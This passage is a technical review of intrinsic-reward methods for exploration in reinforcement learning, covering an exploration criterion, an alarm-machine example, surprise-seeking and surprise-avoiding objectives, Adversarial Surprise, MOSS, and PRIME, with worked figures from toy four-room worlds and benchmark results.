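### Judging exploration by the record it leaves

These tests show where an objective rewards the agent for staying, but not whether the agent collects good evidence about its world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a criterion for that. One way of acting explores better than another if someone could use a record of what it observed to simulate what the other would have observed, but couldn't do the reverse. The simulated record must have the right probabilities in every possible world, and it must be produced without knowing which world is real. There is no limit on how long the agent may take to collect the record used for the simulation.

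In the four-room world, an agent that has only watched static and one that has only sat in the dark could each write out the other's record, because both know how the rooms work. Neither could reproduce the clue room, because they could do no better than make up symbols with even odds, while the real symbols match the hidden bit 90% of the time. The criterion therefore ranks the two trapped agents equally, and both below an agent that keeps visiting the clue room.

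This measure doesn't penalize wasted time. The agent with the visit-count bonus spends 53% of its time in the static room, but by this measure it explores as well as any agent could, because it never stops visiting the clue room. The agent that goes to eat when it is 729/730 sure of the bit scores worse, because one that kept looking would eventually have better evidence. This makes sense for a measure of exploration alone, but a designer who wants the agent to eat can't use it to judge the whole objective.

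### The alarm machine

The main example in Viteri and colleagues' paper is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display shows a digit that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes blank. In play mode, the display doesn't reveal this, but it stays on. The agent's choice of button sets the digit, and a coin toss sets the colour. The agent knows these rules and can tell when the alarm rings in both modes.

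An agent that inspected could reproduce the record of one that played by writing down when the alarm rang, if it did, and tossing coins for the colours. But after any period of silence, an agent that played can't tell an alarm that will ring later from one that never will. It has to guess, and a fair guess is wrong half the time. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error rate is (1 − s)/2.

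Even so, several well-known rewards favour play. Viteri and colleagues' count bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has made N times before. After inspection the display is blank, so almost every observation is the same, and an agent that inspects earns at most 16.4 points over 64 steps. An agent that plays and always presses the button for the digit 1 can expect about 24. Over any fixed period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips inspection.

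An agent that seeks surprise also skips inspection, because every coin toss for the colour brings another bit of surprisal. An agent that seeks empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence what it will observe, skips inspection too. In play mode its choice of button determines the next digit, which is worth 1 bit, whereas nothing it does after inspection changes what it sees. The playing agent gets variety and control from a display it already understood.

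The alarm machine is a harsh example because the choice is permanent. An agent with a visit-count bonus can always return to the clue room, but its first choice in the alarm machine prevents it from ever learning the answer.

The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and varied results, fails only in part. In another example, one button reveals a hidden bit and a second leads at random to one of two uninformative places. The best policy under this principle presses the revealing button a third of the time, because the place with the answer and the two random places count as equally good destinations.

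Compression progress has a different weakness. Suppose one of two buttons reveals a hidden bit, the other gives a coin toss, and the machine then repeats whatever came up. If the compressor is given only the record, and not which button is which, the two kinds of record look alike. The reward therefore can't depend on which button reveals the hidden bit, and Viteri and colleagues prove that for one of the two wirings, an optimal policy presses the wrong button. They leave open what happens if the compressor is also given the wiring.

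### Three bits in stages or four at once

Rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection in the alarm machine, provided that late rewards count for less than early ones. They disagree in an example with four hidden bits, which make 16 equally likely worlds. One button reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and never the fourth. The total rewards are these:

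| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in their square roots | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

In the last row, learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds. Those worlds lose a total probability of 0.5 and the other half gain 0.5, so the absolute change is 1, and learning three bits one at a time earns 3. When the agent learns all four bits at once, the 15 worlds it rules out lose 15/16 and the true one gains 15/16, which earns only 1.88. Because this reward adds up the size of every change in belief, an agent can earn more by taking several steps and ending up knowing less. Information gain, by contrast, adds up on average to the total fall in uncertainty, however many steps the agent takes.

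Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the theoretically best reward for curiosity. Viteri and colleagues prove that a way of acting that explores strictly better always has higher total information gain, provided that the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each of them some probability at the start, and late rewards count as much as early ones. The four-room world meets the first two conditions with its two possible worlds. If late rewards count less, an agent may settle for too little information. For example, if each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, 2 bits ten steps later are worth only 0.70 bits now, so the agent would prefer 1 bit now.

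The alarm machine breaks the first condition because the delay can have infinitely many values. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing and 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the successive times it could ring, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and, on average, another bit by listening. An agent that plays gains the same 2 bits by listening, but later. If the total counts late rewards in full, every policy earns 2 bits and information gain gives no reason to inspect. With a time limit or a discount on late rewards, inspecting earns more. So neither way of treating late rewards is safe in every world.

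How much this tie matters depends on how far the designer trusts the starting probabilities. After ten silent checks, the agent that played puts the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand. The missing answer still counts as an error of one half, because the criterion scores every policy in the worst possible world, where the alarm rings after the agent's last check. A designer who cares about average performance could reasonably accept the tie.

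Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, however many worlds are possible. The score is a weighted sum of errors, one for each thing that a good record should reproduce. But no program can calculate such a score for every policy. For example, an agent might run another program in the background and look up a hidden bit only if that program finishes. Scoring this agent would require knowing whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this.

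Perfect exploration may also be impossible. For example, if the agent's first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other permanently inaccessible, no policy can reproduce both.

One can calculate a limited version of the score for small problems. Viteri and colleagues planned three-step policies for 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds and tested how well the records could reproduce four-step ones. Policies that minimized the average three-step error did better than policies that maximized the squared change in beliefs in 18 sets, and worse in two. However, in their earlier benchmark, which used ten sets and a different score, the criterion never did better than the squared change and did worse in five sets. The criterion is useful for finding flaws in a reward on paper, but there is little evidence yet that it is a better reward itself.

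### Two policies in one body

Some designers have tried to escape both traps by combining the two drives. Adding the rewards together doesn't work, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. With weight a on seeking surprise and b on avoiding it, the sum is

a × (−log p) + b × log p = (b − a) log p

The drive with the larger weight wins, and equal weights leave no reward at all.

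Fickinger and colleagues' method, Adversarial Surprise, has two policies, Explore and Control, take turns with the same body.

1. Explore acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. Control takes over. It earns log p(o) for each observation o, as in SMiRL, where p is a density model of the current episode.
3. Explore receives the negative of Control's total as a reward for the last step of its own turn.
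4. The two keep alternating until the episode ends.

Explore therefore gains by leaving the agent in a place that will keep surprising Control. In practice, Fickinger and colleagues counted surprise only in the second half of each Control turn, so that Control could encounter some surprise without penalty on the way to a calmer place.

Their argument that this leads to exploration starts with the case where no two places look alike. The entropy of an agent's observations is then the average noise in the places it visits plus the entropy of the places themselves. An agent that maximizes this total visits a place with h bits of noise 2^h times as often as a place with no noise. Once it knew the hidden bit, it would spend 54% of its time in the static room, and a screen with 20 random black-or-white pixels would get about a million visits for every visit to the dark room. But if Control can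 always reach a quiet place by the end of its turn, noise no longer helps Explore, which can then increase Control's surprise only by varying the places. From this, Fickinger and colleagues prove that every place is within one Control turn of somewhere the agent goes.

The proof assumes that the agent always has a quiet place, such as a dark room, exactly one Control turn away. If leaving the static room took longer than one Control turn, Explore could win every round by going there. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem may not ensure that the agent ever sees the clue. In the four-room world, every room is one step from every other, so if a Control turn lasts one step, an agent that never leaves the dark room is already within one turn of every room.

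In the mazes with random lights, the agent visited all four rooms during training, and more rooms per episode than agents trained with random network distillation (RND) or SMiRL. Control first learned to retreat to a dark room, and Explore learned to go back to the lights. Control then learned to lock a door, which made it harder for Explore to return. Each policy had headed for its expected trap, and the door-locking skill came from the conflict between them.

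Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without using the games' points, then measured their scores. Adversarial Surprise beat RND, SMiRL and two other methods in three of the games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding cars keeps things familiar. RND's score often fell during training as its bonus shrank, which is the failure covered by the last of the five tests.

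Adversarial Surprise did less well when Zhao and colleagues tested it on simulated robots. They first trained the agents without a task, then briefly on each of 12 tasks. Even with the better of its two policies, Adversarial Surprise scored higher than RND on only six tasks and lower than Zhao and colleagues' own method, Mixture of Surprises (MOSS), on 11.

MOSS uses a single network with two sets of skills. The agent earns reward for varied movements in the first half of each episode and for repetitive ones in the second half. To test it against noise, Zhao and colleagues added random jitter to 30% of a walking robot's actions. This hardly affected MOSS, but it hurt the same method without the surprise-avoiding half. The jitter was present wherever the robot went, so the test doesn't show whether MOSS would settle in front of a noisy screen. MOSS also switches halfway through each episode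 regardless of what is happening, so in the four-room world an agent could spend the first half in the static room and the second half in the dark room, and earn high reward in both.

### Letting the agent choose the direction

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent itself choose whether to raise or lower surprise. At the start of each episode, an algorithm picks one of the two directions. It favours the one that has worked better so far, with a bonus for the one it has tried less. Its feedback after the episode is

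f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states that the agent visited and H_random is the figure for an agent that acts at random. The reasoning is that an agent whose entropy differs a lot from the random agent's must be controlling its surroundings. These were the results:

| Environment | Direction it settled on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Raise surprise | Reached the exit consistently |
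| Tetris | Lower surprise | Survived to the end of the game |
| Butterflies, large map | Lower surprise | Caught more than half |
| Butterflies, small map | Raise surprise | Learned to avoid them |
| Large map, crowded with butterflies | Raise surprise | Learned to avoid them |
| Large map, moderate numbers | Kept changing | No settled behaviour |

The agent chooses wrongly on the crowded map because a random agent already catches many butterflies there. Catching a few more hardly changes the entropy, but avoiding them changes it a lot. The measure is also no help to the agent when the task has little to do with entropy. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the game's points had about the same entropy as a random one.

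A more basic problem is that choosing whether to raise or lower surprise only decides which trap the agent can fall into, as the four-room world shows. Over a long episode, an agent that picks rooms at random has observations with an entropy of 2.62 bits. The most varied behaviour possible raises this by only 10%, to 2.88 bits, whereas staying in the dark room lowers it by 100%. The algorithm therefore chooses to lower surprise, and the agent ends up in the dark room or, with luck, the kitchen. If the static screen has 512 patterns instead of four, the random agent's entropy is 4.37 bits and the highest possible is 9.01, an increase of 106%. The algorithm then chooses to raise surprise, and the agent spends over 99% of its time watching static.

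Hugessen and colleagues had criticized Adversarial Surprise for unstable training and both earlier methods for switching on a fixed schedule. Furutanpey and Dustdar add the objection that switching in general changes the agent's reward even when nothing in the environment has changed. Their agent, PRIME, instead has a single reward, which stays fixed for a set period before each update. The ideal form of this reward is the information gain minus a weight times the remaining noise, and the weight was 0.5 in their experiments.

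In the four-room world, this ideal reward is 0 in the dark room and the kitchen, −1 in the static room, and 0.531 − 0.234 = 0.297 for a first look at the clue. A second look would score 0.211 − 0.234 = −0.023, so the agent would leave after one look, only 90% sure of the bit. The working version is slower to leave because it reduces the penalty when the next few steps are still likely to reveal something new. The disagreement among its networks was meant to measure ignorance but was close to zero, so the working version also replaces the information gain with a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits.

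PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, slightly more than RND's 3.26, but its best result in the maze was worse than RND's. Unexpectedly, it seems to have caught butterflies because its visit counts depended on how many were left, so every catch put the agent in a situation it had seen less often. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe this as novelty-seeking, so the result is weak evidence that one reward produces both drives. They have not yet compared PRIME with the switching methods.

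Furutanpey and Dustdar also argue that PRIME has no dark-room problem, because it avoids noise only when its options are equally informative. But once the agent knows the hidden bit, all four rooms are equally informative. If the cook burns one meal in a hundred, the kitchen has 0.081 bits of noise and scores −0.040, so the agent always chooses the dark room. They intend a task reward to take over at this stage, and here 0.05 points per good meal would be enough.
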